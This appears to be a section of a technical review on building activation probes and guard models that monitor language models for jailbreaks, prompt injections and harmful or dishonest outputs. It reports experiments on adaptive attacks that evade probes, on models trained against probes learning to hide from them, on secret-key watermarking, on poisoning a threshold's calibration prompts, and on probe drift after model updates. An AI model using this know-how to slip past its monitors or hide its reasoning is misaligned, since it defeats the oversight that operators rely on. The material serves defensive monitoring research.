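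| Detector | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDyn, fixed attacks | AgentDyn, adaptive | AgentDyn, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 52.5 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 35.1 | 46.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 (fine-tuned) | 56.1 | 49.7 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 35.6 | 36.7 |
| PIGuard (fine-tuned) | 0.0 | 26.7 | 44.5 | 4.2 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ProtectAI (fine-tuned) | 7.9 | 16.0 | 47.4 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
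| Liu and colleagues (frozen) | 0.0 | 8.0 | 57.6 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 36.7 |

PIGuard and the frozen monitor both stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo, so fixed attacks alone would have shown no difference in security between them. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard let through more than three times as many attacks as the frozen monitor.

Freezing may not explain the frozen monitor's lead under adaptive attack. The monitor also used the user's request and the surrounding text, which most injection detectors ignore, and its training data came from an AI model that had seen examples from three groups of AgentDojo tasks. AgentDyn is the fairer test because it adds unfamiliar tools and goals, and the frozen monitor's lead was smaller there.

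Liu and colleagues then trained the head on attacks as well, using the loss

α × (loss on attacked examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on original examples)

The attacked examples came from two methods. One shifted the vectors slightly in the direction that most increased the loss, even if no real sentence would produce the resulting vectors. The other used a language model to paraphrase the malicious sentences. Both methods gave nearly the same trade-off between security and completed tasks. On AgentDojo, this training could reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks to zero with a modest drop in completed tasks.

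The researchers improved security on banking and Slack tasks with little or no loss in completed tasks, but on GitHub tasks they lost many completed tasks for a small gain in security. A builder can therefore make a monitor more robust without changing its backbone, but has to choose α using data from the intended application.

### The case for using the monitored model's activations

Liu and colleagues' monitor uses an encoder separate from the monitored model. A probe on the monitored model itself may have an advantage over any separate monitor when an attacker translates a harmful request or hides it in a cipher. A text guard may fail to extract the request's meaning, but the monitored model has to extract it to give a useful answer, so its activations should contain some sign of that meaning.

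Early evidence supported this idea. The 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* reported that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and more robust at every level of attacker access tested. The probes' errors were also uncorrelated with the classifiers', so the paper recommended using both.

More recently, Aremu and colleagues compared four monitors for Qwen2.5-7B: two public guard models with 8 billion parameters each, a probe on Qwen's activations, and their own monitor, which they call activation watermarking. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

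| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken (templates) | 64 | 61 | 33 | 46 |
| DeepInception (templates) | 85 | 77 | 86 | 67 |
| Multilingual (translation) | 66 | 39 | 62 | 34 |
| AutoDAN (automated search) | 90 | 88 | 75 | 68 |
| AutoDAN, adapted to the monitor | 85 | 79 | 93 | 37 |

On the four non-adaptive attacks, the probe's AUROC matched or exceeded that of both guards. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it did better than Qwen3Guard on two attacks and worse on the other two. On translated attacks, the probe had a higher AUROC than Qwen3Guard (0.95 against 0.92) but missed more harmful answers (62% against 39%).

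A probe can also fail to use a meaning that the monitored model represents. Kramár and colleagues' probe on Gemini Flash missed twice as many disguised cyberattack requests as Flash itself did when asked to judge them. If a model understands a request, the relevant information is probably somewhere inside it, but a particular probe head at one layer won't necessarily find it.

### The case against

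A probe on the monitored model classifies the same activations that produce the model's answer, and the attacker's prompt determines those activations. A separate guard has different weights, so an attacker has to find text that works on both networks.

A probe's direction also depends largely on the monitored model rather than on any secret choice by the builder, so someone with the model's weights and similar training data can find nearly the same direction. In Aremu and colleagues' test, practising on an independently trained probe raised the share of harmful answers the real probe missed from 75% to 93%.

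A linear probe's boundary is also simple, because the activations can move in any direction perpendicular to its weight vector w without affecting the score. A more complicated head isn't necessarily safer. Shafahi and colleagues put a head with five hidden layers on an ordinary image backbone, and it seemed to withstand 6.6% of attacks. A different attack reduced that to zero, so the apparent robustness came from a weakness in the first test.

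Both determined attackers and models trained against a probe have evaded fixed probes.

The results don't establish that text guards are safer against adaptive attackers. Aremu and colleagues' attackers prepared for both guards by practising on a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. Real attackers could download exact copies of both, so the miss rates of 85% and 79% are probably too low. The red-teaming of *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't establish which kind of monitor is safer either, because its final system combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier.

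### Giving the monitored model a secret signal

Activation watermarking makes the monitor harder to copy by training the monitored model to produce a secret signal. The provider uses a secret key to generate a random direction for each chosen layer. Fine-tuning then moves the activations towards these directions during harmful answers and away from them during harmless ones. For each token t, the loss is

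harmful answer: KL_t − λ·r_t·c_t

harmless answer: KL_t + λ·r_t·c_t

KL_t penalizes changes to the model's output probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the signal. The cosine similarity c_t measures how closely the activations align with the secret directions. The weight r_t rises from 0 to 1 over the answer because harmful content usually becomes more explicit later. In use, the monitor takes a weighted average of c_t over the answer and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

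Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. An attacker who learns to avoid one key's direction has therefore learned little about another's. When attackers practised on monitors with the wrong key, the real monitor missed an average of 37% of harmful answers. When they practised on four wrong keys at once, a monitor with a fifth key missed about the same share.

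This makes the watermark look stronger than it is, because it missed 68% of harmful answers from the ordinary AutoDAN attack. If practising on the wrong key simply didn't help the attacker, the watermark should still have missed about 68%, so the two sets of prompts may have differed in some other way. An attacker could also use the ordinary attack. Under the attack that worked best against each monitor, the watermark missed 68% of harmful answers, Qwen3Guard 88%, Llama Guard 3 90% and the probe 93%.

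Aremu and colleagues trained the probe on the same data and layers as the watermark to isolate the effect of the key. But they trained the monitored model's weights only for the watermark. That training may explain why the watermark did better on three of the four ordinary attacks, where the key gives no obvious advantage. The comparison between keys is better evidence that secrecy itself helps.

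The watermark slightly reduced the monitored model's scores on six of seven general benchmarks, by up to 2.2 points on a coding test. The researchers didn't test attackers who could query the deployed monitor. Such attackers could learn about the real key from its decisions, so the results apply best to a system that records flags without revealing them.

### Refreshing the probe while the model trains

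If training rewards low probe scores, the monitored model may also learn to evade the probe by changing its activations without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested whether refreshing the probe during training prevents this.

The researchers started with two models that complied with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and the other was Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse. They trained LoRA adapters to lower a harmfulness probe's score on the models' own answers. For a single probe with logit z, the loss for each token was

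max(0, 1 + z)

This is zero once z is −1 or lower. A separate KL penalty limited changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers, and their score on StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful answers are, never fell below 0.40. In other runs, the researchers trained the probe for a few more steps after each change to the model, using the same labelled examples but the model's new activations. Harmfulness then fell substantially, while the models' general abilities stayed close to their original level.

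The method also worked for honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against refreshed dishonesty probes and tested it on MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several used together.

Training against the probes did not make harmfulness or dishonesty much harder to detect. Linear probes trained from scratch on the finished models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for harmfulness and 0.99 for dishonesty on the original models. These tests used prepared examples from the same source as the probes' training data, so they don't show how well a probe would detect new kinds of harm in the models' own answers.

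The change in behaviour was not always good. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often treated a request as if it meant something innocent, and many answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text. The honesty experiments didn't have this problem. The models also resisted some standard jailbreaks better than before, but nobody had designed those attacks to defeat this kind of training.

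Refreshing a probe in this way helps when the model has changed, but not when someone finds a prompt that evades the probe. In that case, the model's activations for the old labelled examples would be unchanged, so retraining on them would produce much the same probe, and the builder would need examples of the new attack.

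## What happens to a monitor when the monitored model is updated?

A probe on the monitored model can fail even if nobody attacks it. Its builder froze the backbone while training the head, but the model's owner will eventually compress, fine-tune or replace the model. The probe then applies its old weights to new activations. In most of the updates that researchers have tested, harmful prompts still scored above harmless ones, but the scores often moved relative to the threshold, which changed the error rates. Resetting the threshold takes little effort, but builders won't know they need to unless they measure the error rates again.

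The problem comes from using the monitored model's activations, not from freezing the backbone. Galinkin and Sablotny's frozen backbone is a separate embedding model, so updates to the chat model don't affect it. LoRA-Guard trains its adapters, but they depend on the monitored model's weights, so an update could disrupt them too. Kramár and colleagues report that Google already runs misuse probes on user-facing versions of Gemini, so maintaining monitors across model updates is a practical concern.

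### How a threshold can fail while the ranking holds

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC stays the same because the prompts stay in the same order, but the error rates at that threshold change.

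| Scores | False positive rate | True positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

A linear probe's scores all shift equally if the update adds the same vector d to every activation vector h:

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

If an update shifts every activation by the same vector d, the scores of a linear probe with weights w each change by w·d. If d is perpendicular to w, the scores don't change, however large d is. The overall size of the change in a model's activations is therefore a poor guide to whether its probe still works.

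### Which updates damage the ranking?

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of model update. Some updates quantized the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. Others added LoRA adapters for general instructions, safety or privacy, or merged those adapters permanently into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a quantized model.

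The probes covered four tasks and six layers, giving 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training run.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantization | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
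| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization aims to preserve a model's outputs, and it evidently preserved most of what the probes needed as well. Fine-tuning has no such aim.

The damage also depended on the task. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for a task that Duan calls refusal-compliance. The 57% figure may be partly due to the choice of updates, because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal information from text.

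The refusal-compliance probes distinguished XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe prompts that contain alarming words. Their median loss over all updates was only 0.005. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, and their probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 on average on the same prompts. Some of the gap may come from comparing averages with a median that includes quantization. Still, a task that was stable under one fine-tuning dataset may not be stable under another.

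AUROC understates the loss at strict thresholds. For harmful requests, Duan found a median AUROC loss of 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. In a smaller test, probes on the models' answers lost more AUROC than probes on prompts (0.082 against 0.030), which matters for monitors that score an answer as the model writes it.

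Larger updates don't necessarily degrade a monitor more. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base model on a stronger model's output. The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

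The ranking held even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two classes formed round clusters of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction would keep a fraction cos θ of their separation. For the reasoning models, that formula predicts 82% to 86% of the separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probes' weights, where it doesn't affect the score.

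Differences in the probes may explain why Tsatsos found less damage than Duan. Tsatsos chose the best layer using training data and averaged the last eight tokens, whereas Duan counted six layers equally and used only the last token. Neither study isolates these factors.

### Realigning the activations

Fine-tuning usually moved the information Duan's probes needed without destroying it. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases Duan checked. The old probes should therefore work again if a builder can convert the new activations back into the old form.

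Duan's method for reusing a probe after a model update needs no labels. The builder runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that approximately maps each new activation vector h to the corresponding old one. The unchanged probe then scores Ah instead of h. The builder has to store the old model's activations before the update or keep a copy of its weights.

Of the 216 cases in the repair test, 111 needed repair, and realignment fixed all 111. Duan counted a case as fixed if the probe regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but recovery was often almost complete. Privacy probes, for example, had an AUROC of 0.855 before the updates and between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair. Deliberately mismatching the old and new activations made the probes worse, so the correct pairing was necessary. Duan judged these repairs only by AUROC,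 which doesn't show whether the old threshold works again.

### Error rates after public model updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how backbone updates affect a probe's threshold. They trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the backbone with a later public version. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates. The table shows seven of the tests; the first four use prompts from Aegis 2.0 and the other three use WildGuardMix, another safety dataset.

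| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base → chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
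| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised → preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier of 17.4 is the average ratio over many splits of the data, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two figures. Across all 18 tests, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, and no probe would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

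The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests on updates to base models. In the nine tests on later chat versions and individual stages of chat training, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Updates to finished chat models may be less likely to cause such large increases, but Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets of tests, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

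The most worrying case is the update of Mistral's chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2, after which the probe caught half as many harmful prompts and its false alarms almost disappeared. An operator who looked only at the number of flags could mistake this for an improvement. This pattern appeared in only one of the 18 tests, which is too few to estimate how common it is.

Fine-tuning a model for safety can disrupt its probe more than general fine-tuning does. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B on either Alpaca's everyday instructions or a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. After 25 training steps, the average activation for harmless prompts had moved by 29 units with Alpaca and 51 with the safety data, where one unit is a feature's standard deviation. Nearly all of this movement was perpendicular to the probe's weights, with about 0.04 units along them for Alpaca and 2.1 for the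 safety data. At the worst layer, the false positive rate reached 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data. Each result comes from a single training run.

Malicious fine-tuning can also leave a probe's ranking intact but make its old threshold unreliable. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on up to 100 harmful examples to remove their refusals. On the fine-tuned Llama models, probes from the original model kept an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.997. But across six models fine-tuned on 100 examples, accuracy at the old threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests, where guessing would give 50%.

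### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the builder runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the new threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. This requires no new labels. In Shire and Kim's nine tests on updates to base models, doing this with 1,000 prompts brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless traffic the monitor receives.

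The same prompts can be used to check whether the threshold needs to be reset. Shire and Kim counted how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold before and after each update, at every layer they tested. Comparing the counts identified 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified only 2%. The comparison wrongly flagged 11% of the other cases.

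A reset controls false alarms but can't restore lost detection. After the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. When Lee and colleagues recalibrated with harmless prompts on four of their models, accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%.

Realigning a probe doesn't replace a reset. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map in 27 tests, nine of them on their own fine-tuned models. With ridge regression, the false positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, it was off by that much in 13 of them. A builder who realigns a probe should measure its false positive rate afterwards.

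The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is set so that at most ten prompts reach it. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, only those ten reach the new threshold, which ends up above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

### Carrying a probe to a different model

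Realignment works between versions of one model, but a replacement model may have a different number of layers or longer activation vectors. Even if the sizes match, the same coordinate may mean something different in each model. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same dimensions, the probes did no better than guessing on the study's main tasks.

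Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoid this problem by describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors. The angle between activation vectors u and v is

arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Suppose an input has the activation vector (1, 0) in one model, and two anchors have (1, 1) and (0, 1). The input's angles to the anchors are 45 and 90 degrees. If a second model has the same activations rotated by a quarter turn, the input becomes (0, 1) and the anchors become (−1, 1) and (−1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) would score the input 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. But the angles are still 45 and 90 degrees, so a probe trained on them would give the same score in both.

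Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one vector and computed its angles to 300 or 600 anchors. To use the probe on a new model, they only had to run the anchors through that model, without labels or further training. They chose which model's probe to transfer by testing the candidates on other models. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
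|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Correct option, MMLU (two choices) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |

Transferred probes lost more accuracy on the safety tasks than on MMLU, and they were less reliable on models from other families. On BeaverTails, AUROC fell to 0.630 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B, though these models gave so few unsafe answers that the estimates are uncertain. The evidence of failure is clearer on maths, where the transferred probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B and a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but in a form that the transferred probe could not use.

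Anchored probes also degraded less when the owner fine-tuned the same model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B for refusals lowered their AUROC by at most 0.012, compared with 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary single-layer probes. Combining layers may account for much of this advantage, because single-layer anchored probes lost 0.065 to 0.130.

### Upkeep compared with a separate guard

A separate guard model keeps its own weights when the monitored model changes. The update doesn't directly affect the input of a guard that classifies only users' prompts, but a guard that also classifies answers may receive text unlike its training data. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that guards' F1 scores, and the accuracy of their stated probabilities, varied considerably depending on which model wrote the answers. Guards trained on answers from several models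 generalized better.

| Change | Probe on the monitored model | Separate fine-tuned guard |
|---|---|---|
| Owner quantizes the model | Measure false positives on stored prompts; reset the threshold if necessary | Usually nothing |
| Owner fine-tunes the model | Do the same; also test the ranking on labelled prompts, and realign or retrain the head if it has worsened | Check error rates on the new answers |
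| Owner switches to a different model | Choose a layer, train a new head and set a threshold, or try an anchored probe | Check error rates on the new answers |
| New kinds of attack appear | Label examples, retrain the head and reset the threshold | Label examples, retrain the guard and reset the threshold |

Retraining a probe rarely requires relabelling prompts, because a prompt that asks for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it. The builder can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and fit a new probe, much as the researchers in the previous section did when they refreshed probes during training. Labels on answers are less reusable because a new model hallucinates different claims, so a hallucination probe may need examples from the new model's answers.

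A probe retrained on the updated model can be more accurate than the original. Wu and Wei trained probes on successive versions of OLMo-3, an open language model, to recognize true statements. The probes made fewer errors on the chat-trained and reasoning-trained versions than on the base model, regardless of the number of training labels.

Both kinds of monitor need upkeep as new attacks appear. *Confidently Wrong* cites earlier research in which deployed filters missed more attacks over months as attackers changed their methods. Retraining a guard costs more than retraining a probe's head, but the guard's builder can choose when to do it. A probe's builder has to be ready whenever the model's owner releases an update, and needs access to the new model beforehand to avoid running the probe with an untested threshold.

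## What options lie between a frozen and a fully trained backbone?

A builder can get some of the benefits of adapting the backbone without letting narrow training data change all its features. LP-FT, KL-penalized LoRA and retraining only the final layers do this by limiting how much training changes the weights. Other methods add an instruction to the prompt, partly undo the fine-tuning afterwards, or give the head more of the frozen model's activations. Instructions and larger heads have improved monitors in direct tests. The evidence for partly undoing fine-tuning comes mostly from image classifiers.

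### Adding an instruction before the probe

A token's activation depends on all the text before it, so a builder can change a probe's input features by adding text. Prompted probing, the method behind Cunningham and colleagues' suffix probe, adds an instruction after the user's message and scores the activation at the instruction's last token, where attention can combine evidence from the whole message.

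David and Fomin tested which instructions help. They trained linear probes on three models, using 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and harmless chat, and left out one dataset at a time. Nine of the datasets contain malicious prompts, which the researchers ranked against a shared pool of harmless ones. The table shows the average change in AUROC compared with a probe with no suffix.

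| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.013 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.004 | +0.008 | +0.006 |
| Make a decision, with no answer format | +0.021 | −0.003 | +0.004 |
| Classify by grammar | +0.020 | +0.009 | +0.023 |
| Classify by length | −0.016 | +0.012 | +0.031 |
| Classify as A or B | +0.036 | +0.012 | +0.027 |
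| Classify as malicious or benign | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.032 |

The malicious-or-benign suffix improved the probe in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. It helped most where the original probe was weak. On Llama, for example, it raised AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. Qwen's probe had less room to improve because it already averaged 0.94.

Meaningless labels (A or B) improved the ranking about as much as meaningful ones (malicious or benign), but they were much less useful at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the Llama probe caught 31% of malicious prompts with no suffix, 22% with the A-or-B suffix and 51% with the malicious-or-benign suffix. On Gemma, the figures were 18%, 35% and 42%. David and Fomin warn that results at this threshold are noisy, but the meaningful labels beat A or B on all nine datasets for both models.

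Why the suffixes work is less clear. David and Fomin also tested heads that pool activations from all tokens, at two layers in each model. Averaged over their 24 combinations of model, layer and head, the malicious-or-benign suffix raised AUROC by about 0.013, and the unrelated fact raised it by 0.009. Most of the benefit for these heads therefore seems to come from adding text at all, not from asking the model to classify.

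On Gemma, suffixes made attacks from different sources look more alike. Without a suffix, the directions from harmless to malicious activations were almost perpendicular across sources, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Classification suffixes raised the average to 0.90. This can't explain the improvement on Llama, where a direction from some sources already worked well on others without a suffix (AUROC 0.93), and adding one barely changed that.

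The suffix adds little computation. The server saves its intermediate results for the user's message, processes about 29 extra tokens, then discards those tokens and generates the answer from the saved results, so the monitor doesn't change the answer. Like Greenewald and colleagues' switchable adapter, the suffix suits checks on prompts and finished answers better than token-by-token monitoring. David and Fomin tested only chat-style prompts, not long conversations or the outputs of an agent's tools.

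### When labelled examples are scarce

Prompted probing is most useful when a builder has few labels. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested it on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Their probes detected harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes generally needed the fewest examples, and their advantage over ordinary probes was largest with small training sets.

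Prompted probes also transferred well. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, then repeated the test across two formats, single messages and conversations. In all four comparisons, prompted probes did at least as well out of distribution as ordinary probes with similar in-distribution scores.

Putting the question only after the text worked almost as well as putting it both before and after, and takes much less compute when a monitor has several categories. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens and the monitor asks ten 30-token questions. If each question comes first, the model has to process the conversation ten times, for a total of about 10,300 tokens, but if the questions come last, they can share one pass, for a total of 1,300.

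Tillman and Mossing didn't fine-tune a monitor on the same data. They mention informally that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. The advantage of prompted probing may therefore disappear when labels are plentiful.

They also point out a risk in questioning the monitored model about its own behaviour, which ordinary probes don't do. If training has taught the model to deceive, the question could trigger it to hide what the probe is meant to detect.

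### Sparse-autoencoder features

A builder can also give a probe different features by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network Fomin used to look for shortcuts. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) defines it by two equations:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation vector h into z, a long list of features that are mostly zero. The decoder rebuilds h from z, and training makes its output, ĥ, close to h without using labels.

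Tillman and Mossing trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on roughly 144 billion tokens. They took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, then trained a probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes. With enough labels, this probe generally beat an ordinary probe on the last token. Taking the highest value of each raw activation coordinate made probes worse, probably because one coordinate mixes many meanings, while an SAE feature is more likely to represent a single one.

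The SAE probes generalized less reliably than prompted probes. In two of the four transfer tests, they did worse out of distribution than ordinary probes with similar in-distribution scores. Adding a suffix to an SAE probe helped little. SAE features can also have several meanings, which *ConceptGuard* (2025) identifies as a remaining problem for its SAE-based jailbreak monitor. SAE probes therefore best suit builders who already have a trained SAE and can't process extra tokens for each check.

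### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Weight averaging lets a builder fine-tune the whole backbone and then move it part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, computed each weight as

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

where θ₀ is the original weight, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weight and α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original. An ensemble that averages two networks' outputs has to run both.

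They tested the method on CLIP, an image model that can classify pictures from class names without fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, which they used for fine-tuning, and on five related datasets with different kinds of images.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Only the head trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
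| Average of original and fully fine-tuned, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both of its sources on both measures. Averaging also made the result less sensitive to training settings. Models trained with two different learning rates could differ by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted data, and averaging removed much of this difference.

The earlier example with two inputs shows how averaging can reduce distortion. Fine-tuning from a zero head ended with v = 0.786 and B = (1.272, 1), so the network predicted 0.786 for an input whose true answer was 1. Averaging these values equally with the probe's (v = 1 and B = (1, 1)) gives v = 0.893 and B = (1.136, 1). The prediction for that input rises to 0.893, which halves the error, but the prediction for the training input becomes slightly too high, at 1.014.

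Averaging a LoRA monitor's backbone with the original is especially simple. The adapted layer uses the original weights W plus an update, so averaging it with W multiplies the update by α, the adapted layer's share of the average. A builder can test many values of α without retraining.

Averaging the head is harder, because the original language model has no trained harmfulness head to average with the new one. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) handled the same problem in image models by averaging a linear-probe model with an LP-FT model, and a monitor's builder could do the same. But *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that averaging may work less well if fine-tuning moves the weights too far from their original values.

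No one appears to have published a test of averaging a guard model with its original backbone. In the closest work, *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) merged fine-tuned guards that specialized in one policy (a set of rules about allowed content) with guards trained on many. On seven public datasets, merging raised average F1 from 90.5 to 90.8. Both kinds of guard had already learned to monitor, so this small gain is weak evidence on whether averaging with the original model would prevent distortion.

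Averaging can also undo changes that the builder wants to keep. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged chat models with the base models they came from. The averaged models scored worse on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text generation, as the share of base weights increased. A monitor's builder should therefore choose α using data from several sources, including some not used in training.

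### Retraining only the last layer

A fine-tuned network can rely on a shortcut and still contain the right features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed this with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A network trained only on images where the background matched the type of bird had 38% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background (its worst-group accuracy). On plain grey backgrounds, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 94%. It had learned to recognize the birds, but its head relied too much on the background.

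Their remedy has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole network as usual.
2. Discard the head and freeze the backbone.
3. Train a new head on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of label and shortcut.

On the standard Waterbirds data, where 95% of the backgrounds matched, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

They also tested BERT on detecting toxic comments, a task close to monitoring. The groups depended on whether a comment was toxic and which identities it mentioned, such as a religion or gender. Retraining the head raised accuracy on the worst group from 55.6% to 70.1% but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. A builder has to decide whether higher accuracy on the worst group is worth more errors overall.

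Most of the benefit of last-layer retraining comes from the balance of the new data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement over ordinary training when the new data had the same balance as the old. The tests included BERT on toxic comments. For an attack monitor, the balanced set would need attacks and harmless prompts in both suspicious and ordinary formats. These are the same counterexamples that improved probes on frozen backbones, so a builder who has them should also train a probe on the original backbone for comparison.

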